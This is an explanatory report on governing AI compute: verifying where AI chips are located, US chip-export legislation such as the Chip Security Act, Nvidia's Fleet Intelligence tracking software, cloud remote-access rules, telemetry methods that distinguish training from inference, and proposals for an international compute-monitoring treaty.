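| Network-based estimate | The verifier infers a position from internet addresses, Wi-Fi routers or phone masts | Relies on insecure infrastructure and usually needs an added antenna |
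| Ping | A trusted server times a signed reply | Gives only a rough area and needs a connected chip |

The most precise methods are among the easiest to spoof. According to IAPS, satellite positioning is accurate to 3 to 100 metres, network-based estimates to 50 to 500 metres, and delay-based methods to 10 to 1,000 km. A rough location can be enough for export control. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that knowing which country a chip was in would give BIS far more information than it had, because officials could then separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those worth investigating.

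### What CSET found

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared all these methods in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They used four criteria: verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (whether the result is precise enough to be useful), security (whether the method withstands cheating) and repeatability (whether the verifier can do it again).

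Only physical inspections and pings met all four. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's interview that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The advantage of pings should grow with the number of chips, since a server can ping another thousand chips for very little while an inspector has to travel to each new site.

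A result that holds in 10 million scenarios is robust to an error in any single estimate, but it still depends on the assumptions that the scenarios share. Any model of this kind must assume how many chips smugglers divert and how often each method catches one. The number of diverted chips is unknown, and estimates vary widely. Nobody has observed the detection rates because no government has run such a system against smugglers. If smugglers found a cheap way to fake replies, the result could change. Counting chips detected per dollar also ignores the strength of the evidence. An inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence for a prosecution, while a ping from the wrong country gives investigators only a lead.

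CSET expects pings to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the added cost would deter "unknowable". According to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A ping takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

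Investigating chips that stop responding could be the bottleneck. Suppose a system covered three million chips and 1% of them stopped responding during a year for innocent reasons, such as faults, maintenance or a cut cable. Officials would have 30,000 chips to investigate. Many would be at the same site, so one visit could cover several, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year.

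CSET would first let each company choose its own method, provided it met the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to prescribe one. A single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) would know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales, and would report any found elsewhere. Without such a body, responsibility could pass to a reseller that soon disappears. CSET would also have a BIS-certified third party run the servers, because a chip seller that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

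### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill that would turn these ideas into law. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight introduced it in the House on 15 May. The original version covered the high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these chips would have needed a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The deadline was 180 days after enactment.

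The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A security mechanism can be software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Ping-based verification qualifies, and so do periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. The Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for every covered chip exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the law is enacted.

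The last condition rules out waiting for a new generation of chips, but it also gives companies grounds to argue that a demanding method was not yet feasible on that day. Supporters and critics also disagree about who chooses the method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies may pick the one that suits them, while Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the text as leaving the decision to the Commerce Department. If companies can choose, some may prefer an occasional audit to a daily ping.

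Rehman's main complaint is that the text calls those audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

The bill did not advance on its own, so its sponsors sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out five days later. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson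 and Freifeld, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in it.

On 9 December the package was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The requirements for companies may differ from those in the March text. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, one of the other two chip bills, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

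R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the Chip Security Act to the defence bill has stifled debate about the Act. The complaint seems fair because the Act's effect depends heavily on which mechanisms meet its requirements and who chooses them.

### Feasibility, security and sales

Chipmakers have argued that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

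Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia has been more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster says the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description. The claim therefore rests on the recollection of one sponsor, who has an interest in the bill's success.

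The technical evidence is a better reason to doubt the industry's position, because it suggests that location verification may not require a new chip architecture. Opponents of the original bill said that 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to chip architecture take two to three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that developers had already demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100, using the chip's existing ability to prove its identity. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that Nvidia's own documentation showed that the processors already contained the necessary key. If he is right, a firmware update would be enough, and IAPS estimated the work could take as little as six months.

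Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also lists options that policymakers could introduce in about a year, the same period as in the March text.

The cost also looks modest next to the value of the chips. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS earlier estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 a server each year, $1 million would pay for only ten servers for four years, so the earlier estimate fits a small system better than a worldwide one. The H100 demonstration used Google cloud servers, which suggests that a verifier could rent some of the infrastructure instead of building it.

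The method is hard to dismiss as infeasible, but it remains untested against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

One security objection to tracking features is that they give attackers another way into the chip. R Street subtitled its critique "Building an Attack Surface". An attack surface is the set of points where someone can try to break into a system. Nvidia made a related argument in response to questions from Chinese authorities about its processors. It said that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors and that neither belongs in a GPU.

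Supporters reply that the bill requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A ping reveals a chip's approximate location but not the data it is processing. For data centres deliberately cut off from the internet, the Action Fund points to on-site audits as an alternative.

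This addresses the fear of a compulsory kill switch, but a badly written firmware update could still introduce a flaw. Customers also have some reason to wonder what will follow, because IAPS itself discusses a later step in which regulators could disable or slow a chip whose location they cannot verify. The bill would not require this, but a future law could, and a working location system would make that step easier to carry out.

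The third worry, and probably the one closest to chipmakers' interests, is lost sales. Foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to suppliers such as Huawei, which would reduce both American revenue and the share of the world's chips that Washington could track. IAPS predicts instead that sales could increase, because governments will have less need to ban exports to whole countries if exporters can show where their chips are. Neither side has much evidence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification made sense only while the US government wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that this would last. Congress, at least, still seems to want restrictions. McGuire told Reuters that the December 2026 defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

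### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to track some chips without being legally required to. In May 2025 Jensen Huang still maintained that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). That December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

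On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own post-shipment visits. According to Voltgrid News, Reuters described the plan as new tracking technology meant to stop illegal diversion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines communication delays with server data, so it relies on the same physical principle as a ping.

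Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is enough to undercut the claim that tracking is infeasible, but equivalent to only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count of frontier AI chips worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip models it covered, or what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which Nvidia says work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. Older chips such as the H100 and H200 may therefore be harder to cover this way, even though the H100 can prove its identity in a demonstration.

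The arrangement also lacks the independence that CSET recommends. The seller supplies the software, the customer runs it, and BIS sees the results in an audit. An honest company can use it to prove that its chips are in place, but a company set up to divert chips would presumably try to keep them out of the system. Detecting diversion therefore depends largely on whether Nvidia compares the chips in the system with the chips it sold. The plan does weaken the argument about lost sales, since Nvidia had the most reason to fear driving customers away and has still decided to impose tracking on some of them.

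### What a location leaves out

Neither a ping nor an inspector's visit shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same result in both cases. A Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad doesn't have to move any chips, so better location checks could make renting more attractive than smuggling.

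The United States has started to treat remote access to AI chips as a separate problem. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department remote-access rules worldwide, and McGuire told Reuters that the defence bill would oblige the department to require licences for remote access. Enforcing such a rule requires customer records from the cloud company, which a landmark server cannot provide.

Location data can give a rough estimate of computing capacity. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large groups of chips in one area, which might indicate a cluster above the reporting threshold in the revoked American order (about 100,000 H100s). But the locations are accurate to 20 miles at best, so the chips could be in several unconnected buildings. A company could also split one cluster across distant sites. To learn whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, a regulator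 needs evidence about the workload from the chips, the network or the company that runs them.

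## Monitoring what computing power is used for

### Renting instead of importing

For years, American export law let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

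Rented chips may now matter as much as smuggled ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. If those chips make up most of the 13%, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of well over 400,000 worldwide. That total is rough, because the estimate for ByteDance alone ranges from 10,000 to 200,000.

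Pressure to close the gap grew during 2026. In May, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that keeping frontier AI from China would eventually require limits on cloud access. By August, an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS (2026) said it would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

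An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of total processing performance. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take more than a year to complete 10^25 operations, so the rule applies long before a customer could train a model near the EU's threshold. Linked sites count together towards the limit. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after it has received its chips, and centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

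The rule has two large exceptions. It does not restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres on American soil, though Rogelberg cites a Carnegie Endowment view that these companies probably prefer third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Whether a data centre needs a licence can therefore depend on what its chips are used for, which an outsider can't tell from the rental contract. For example, ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and some of the chips it rents in the United States may be used to recommend videos rather than train models.

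BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Congress may also act, either through the remote-access provision in the defence bill or through the narrower Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.

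### Checking the customer

A cloud provider can't comply with a rule about Chinese customers unless it knows which customers are Chinese. Providers usually find out through know-your-customer checks, which regulators first developed to stop banks from handling criminal money.

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 20,000 chips from a provider in Malaysia for 90 days. The provider first identifies the customer from company registers, payment details and directors' names. It then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, because the November rule treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. Next it calculates the order's total computing power, which for H200s is about 320 million points, 27 times the American limit. If the parent is Chinese, the data centre needs a licence before it can fill an order of that size.

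Orders can also start small and grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, a threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to about 69 million H100 chip-hours. A customer using 480,000 chip-hours a day would trigger a warning set at half that threshold on the 73rd day. The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data.

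In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of those customers' owners. These companies would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions.

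Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule would have closed the gap alone. The proposal covered American providers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company with its own American chips. The rule covers data centres abroad, but not those in the United States.

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. It rates customer checks as near-term. A single provider can do them easily, but coordination between providers is harder. Customers can weaken these checks, and every other kind of monitoring described here, by spreading work over several sites or providers. The countermeasure is shared registration, in which providers record their large customers under a common identifier so that a regulator can add up the orders.

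The Cloud Security Act takes a lighter approach and relies on voluntary reporting. But a provider that reports a large customer may lose the business, while a competitor that doesn't report keeps its customers. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) calls the lack of oversight of cloud operations a "glaring gap", which a voluntary scheme would fill only to the extent that providers cooperated.

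### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's job while it runs without inspecting its contents. For billing and maintenance, providers already record the number and type of chips, how long they run, how they are connected, their network traffic and their power use. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable. Their main weakness is that each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody outside a company sees the chips it runs for its own use.

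In the example, each of the 20,000 chips has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

A computing job that uses about 6 × 10^25 operations is six times the EU's threshold, but the total does not show whether the job was training or inference. That many operations could train a dense model of 400 billion parameters on about 26 trillion tokens, or generate about 78 trillion tokens of answers with it.

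Network traffic gives some evidence of what a cluster is used for. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Low outside traffic therefore suggests training, but it does not prove it, because a company running a finished model on its own documents would also produce little.

The links between chips provide another clue, since the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. The revoked American order required cloud providers to report a cluster only if it had both enough computing speed and networking above 100 gigabits per second. The networking requirement excluded chips that couldn't work together, but it didn't distinguish training from inference, since many inference clusters also have fast links.

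Training and inference (answering users' queries) also differ in how they draw power. During training, thousands of chips work in step and reach peak power together, while chips used for inference peak at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study which found that an operator could safely add about 3% more servers for training, and 21% more for inference, without exceeding the site's power limit.

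Total energy use is a poor measure of how many operations a chip has performed. Nvidia's A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic but only 19.5 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the verifier has to know which format was used. The chip's own sensors add uncertainty, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the A100's total-energy counter.

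### Experiments on telling training from inference

Several research groups have trained software to recognise workloads from such signals. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network traffic and the activity of each chip's cores and memory. The data came from a supercomputer whose users had no reason to disguise their jobs. Ansari therefore rates the method as deployable now where customers cooperate, but only in the near term where they don't. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

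Researchers began to fill that gap within months. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips can report without slowing down. A rival method identifies inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy but makes them run at least 13 times as long. The paper's dataset covers 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. The researchers disguised 59 of the training jobs as other work.

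A verifier may not want to rely on a chip's own readings, since the operator controls the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured an H200 chip from outside with a Rogowski probe, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable without touching the circuit. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

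Training was easiest to recognise at the end of each step, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters, because inference doesn't involve this adjustment. The researchers measured the current ten million times a second, but most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a much simpler sensor might be enough. However, the recordings total only about 78 minutes on a single chip, and a real data centre has far more variety.

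In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's current, fitted a model only to the work the operator had declared (idling and inference), and flagged anything that didn't match. This avoids having to collect examples of every forbidden job. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson alternated training with inference, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

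It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably. A regulator could reduce the problem by acting only when many chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a full-sized cluster.

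The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator runs training during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without showing any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the first recording, and presumably a new one whenever the operator changed its models or chips.

One power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests this idea on a simulated site with one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. Training repeats the same cycle of work, so its power draw has a rhythm. The detector searches for a rhythm that persists while its frequency drifts slowly. The study also estimates what hiding the rhythm would cost an operator. A simulation can show which kind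 of meter is worth building, but its results depend on how closely the simulated power draw resembles a real site's.

Even a perfect classifier would leave legal questions open. Much of reinforcement learning is physically inference, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating synthetic data is also inference, but the European Commission counts it towards training compute. A regulator that banned training above a threshold while allowing inference would have to decide whether to count such work as training.

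### Signed records and repeated work

Attestation offers more direct evidence because the hardware itself signs a statement about what it is or what it has done. When the chip starts, it computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the chip's firmware. It signs the digest the same way it signs a reply to a landmark server, and the verifier compares the digest with a list of approved versions.

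Nvidia's H100 and newer chips can already produce attestations, but a valid attestation shows only that a genuine chip loaded approved software. The same software can run both training and inference, so the verifier still needs a record of what the chip ran afterwards.

With a signed usage log, a chip would record each hour how many operations it had performed, add the digest of the previous entry and sign the result. Nobody could delete or change an entry without breaking the chain of digests. If a customer declared a job of 5 × 10^25 operations and the logs added up to 6.2 × 10^25, the difference of 1.2 × 10^25 would be enough to train an undeclared model above the EU's threshold.

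The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and communication with other chips. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for such a log, because engineers designed them for finding faults and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Two proposed designs would be harder to tamper with. James Petrie's would spread up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would stop working once the operator had used up a licensed allowance of computation. The other would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

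Neither design had a working prototype in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the chips in use had the feature. Even if chipmakers had started in December 2026, a regulator could not have relied on the feature before about 2032.

A verifier could use existing chips to check a declared job by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records the data used between copies. As training proceeds, it gives the verifier a digest of each copy, so that it can't change the copies later without being detected. The verifier later picks a few stretches of training at random, repeats each from its saved copy, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

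The chance of catching a false declaration depends on the number of stretches checked:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share)^(number of checks)

If 5% of the stretches are false, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance is 45%. A 90-day job has 2,160 hours, so repeating 60 of them means redoing about 2.8% of the work, or 1.7 × 10^24 operations in the example. With 1,000 chips, the verifier would need about 50 days. Shorter stretches would reduce this work, but the developer would have to save the model more often and store many more copies.

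Rounding also complicates the comparison, because results differ slightly when thousands of chips add up numbers in a slightly different order. The verifier has to tolerate these small differences without letting a false record pass. A successful check proves that the declared job took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so it has to be combined with a count of their total work. The verifier could check inference in the same way, by running a sample of recorded questions through the declared model and comparing its answers with the recorded ones.

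| Method | In products or daily use | Prototype or experiment | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Billing, chip-hours, traffic and power data | Classifiers that recognise training | Combined records from all providers |
| Outside power sensors | Coarse metering of whole sites | Recognition of jobs on single chips | Monitoring of every chip in a large cluster |
| Attestation | Proof of a chip's identity and firmware | Use of that proof in location checks | Proof of which job a chip ran |
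| Signed usage logs | Unsigned performance counters | None that resists tampering | Tamper-resistant counts of operations |
| Repeating a sample | Saved copies of models during training | Small academic tests | Checks on a frontier training run |

### Monitoring inference

All of these methods were designed mainly for training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that focusing on training is no longer enough, because a finished model can also gain ability from inference compute and access to tools. In the paper's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts.

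Monitoring inference involves far more events than monitoring training. A training customer places one large order for weeks or months of computing. If the 20,000 chips in the example instead served a 400-billion-parameter model with 1,000-token answers, they would produce about 10,000 answers a second. Software sends many of the questions, so even identifying the customer is harder. Only automated screening could handle this volume, and it would have to judge the content of the questions or patterns in an account's behaviour.

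Tools for monitoring what computing power is used for are more mature than those for hardware. Of the 20 inference-time mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, 15 build on technology that major providers already use commercially. The paper's readiness ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive the verifier. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the provider's platform may still work.

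The hardware mechanisms that could give a rival state convincing evidence, such as tamper-resistant metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. So governments can't yet use inference monitoring to check one another, although they can already ask cooperative companies to do it.

These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. For *Beyond Training*, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, which is reasonable agreement on a small sample. The ratings apply only to models that large commercial providers run, and most of the mechanisms would not cover a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

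### Privacy, secrets and small users

The most sensitive information is what people ask a model. A rule that made providers inspect questions could expose medical problems, legal disputes or political views, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs. Recording that a company rented 20,000 chips reveals none of this. The privacy objection is serious for inference but fairly weak for large training orders, unless regulators also demand the training data.

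The greater risk to companies is losing trade secrets. The signals that distinguish training from inference can also reveal a model's design. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites research that reconstructed the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A detailed power recording could therefore help a competitor who obtained it. Checking a training run by repeating part of it is riskier still, because the verifier needs the data and a complete copy of the model.

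The monitoring equipment can itself be attacked. An operator might feed it false readings, and an outsider might use it to get into the data centre. Ansari doesn't think governance hardware can be made tamper-proof and recommends aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering. Nuclear inspectors use the same standard. This goal is more realistic, but somebody has to examine the equipment regularly.

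Confidential computing is the main technical response to concerns about leaks. The chip encrypts the data it is working on and keeps it in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The H100 already supports this. In principle, a checking program that both sides had inspected could run inside the protected area, read the customer's model and data, and output only a short result, such as whether the job stayed below 10^25 operations. Attestation would prove that the agreed program had produced the result.

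Encryption that keeps the provider out also hides evidence of misuse from the provider, so the regulator becomes more dependent on the checking program. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the keys. An American company may be willing to trust Nvidia with them, but a Chinese government agency probably wouldn't be.

A size limit is a simpler answer for small users. Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing and apply customer checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of capacity, which would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. The American limit of about 750 H200s is high enough to exclude small users. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year costs about $13 million, far more than a student or a small start-up would spend. Smaller customers still have to give the provider enough information to show that they aren't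 part of a larger group.

Independent auditors could examine sensitive records and report only their conclusions, so neither the government nor a competitor would see the records themselves. The auditors would need technical skill and access, and the companies they audit should not be able to choose or dismiss them freely. Heim and colleagues add protections against abuse by the regulator, including limits on what it can request, protection for whistleblowers and a right to challenge its decisions in court. A state with independent courts can offer its own companies those guarantees, but a foreign company whose chips that state monitors has much less reason to rely on them.

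## How an international regime would work

No treaty yet limits AI training or requires states to declare their AI chips, but researchers have published several detailed proposals. Most borrow from nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept those inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI counterpart to each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set size. The strictest design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).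 MIRI fears that AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction, and wants to stop anyone from building it until that can be done safely.

### From declaration to response

Suppose 40 states, including the United States and China, combine parts of these proposals into one agreement. A new agency collects declarations and sends inspectors, a council of member states decides disputed cases, and each state has its own AI regulator.

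The states first agree on thresholds. Training above 10^26 operations will need a licence, and any site with more computing power than 10,000 H100 chips will have to be registered. The site threshold must be low enough, relative to the training threshold, that developers have little reason to use an unregistered site. At 40% utilisation, a site just below the threshold would take about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 145 days in 8-bit arithmetic. Both are longer than a large training run usually takes. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the agreement must specify which types of chip it covers.

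The states also need a way to change the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving new models a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. Developers would therefore have to report both test results and compute totals to the agency. Under MIRI's draft, the agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

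Each state then declares its chips. Companies report their large sites to the national regulator, which sends the agency a register. Under MIRI's draft, the register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network links. States would have 120 days to compile it and would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch. The agency can compare the registers with manufacturers' sales records. Belfield thinks a basic chip registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

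In the hypothetical agreement, other states see only national totals. The agency in MIRI's proposal would instead pass everything it received or produced to the United States and China, so that both could run their own checks. A third country that joined would in effect be telling both countries' intelligence services where its computing sites are.

A developer that wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations applies to its national regulator for a licence. The developer submits the planned compute, the site, the dates, a risk assessment and its security arrangements. If the regulator grants the licence, it sends the agency a short notice with the developer's name, the site, the dates and the estimated total compute. Belfield expects national systems to move gradually from notification to risk assessment to advance approval.

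MIRI's draft would require much more information. For any run above 10^22 operations, agency staff could examine all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block such a run in any member state, including runs by the other country's companies.

During the run, the agency compares the licence with chip logs and power readings from the site. Inspectors visit to count the chips and look for signs of tampering. They send their full report to the agency and the inspected state, while other members receive only the conclusion. Ansari considers such visits feasible now, though they can't monitor a site continuously. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites between its own visits.

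*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests four events that should lead the agency to investigate a site more closely: computing patterns that don't match the declared work, credible reports from outsiders, a missed report from the site's hardware, and a training run above the agreed threshold. MIRI also proposes protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum, because a secret project needs staff, some of whom may share the world's worries about it.

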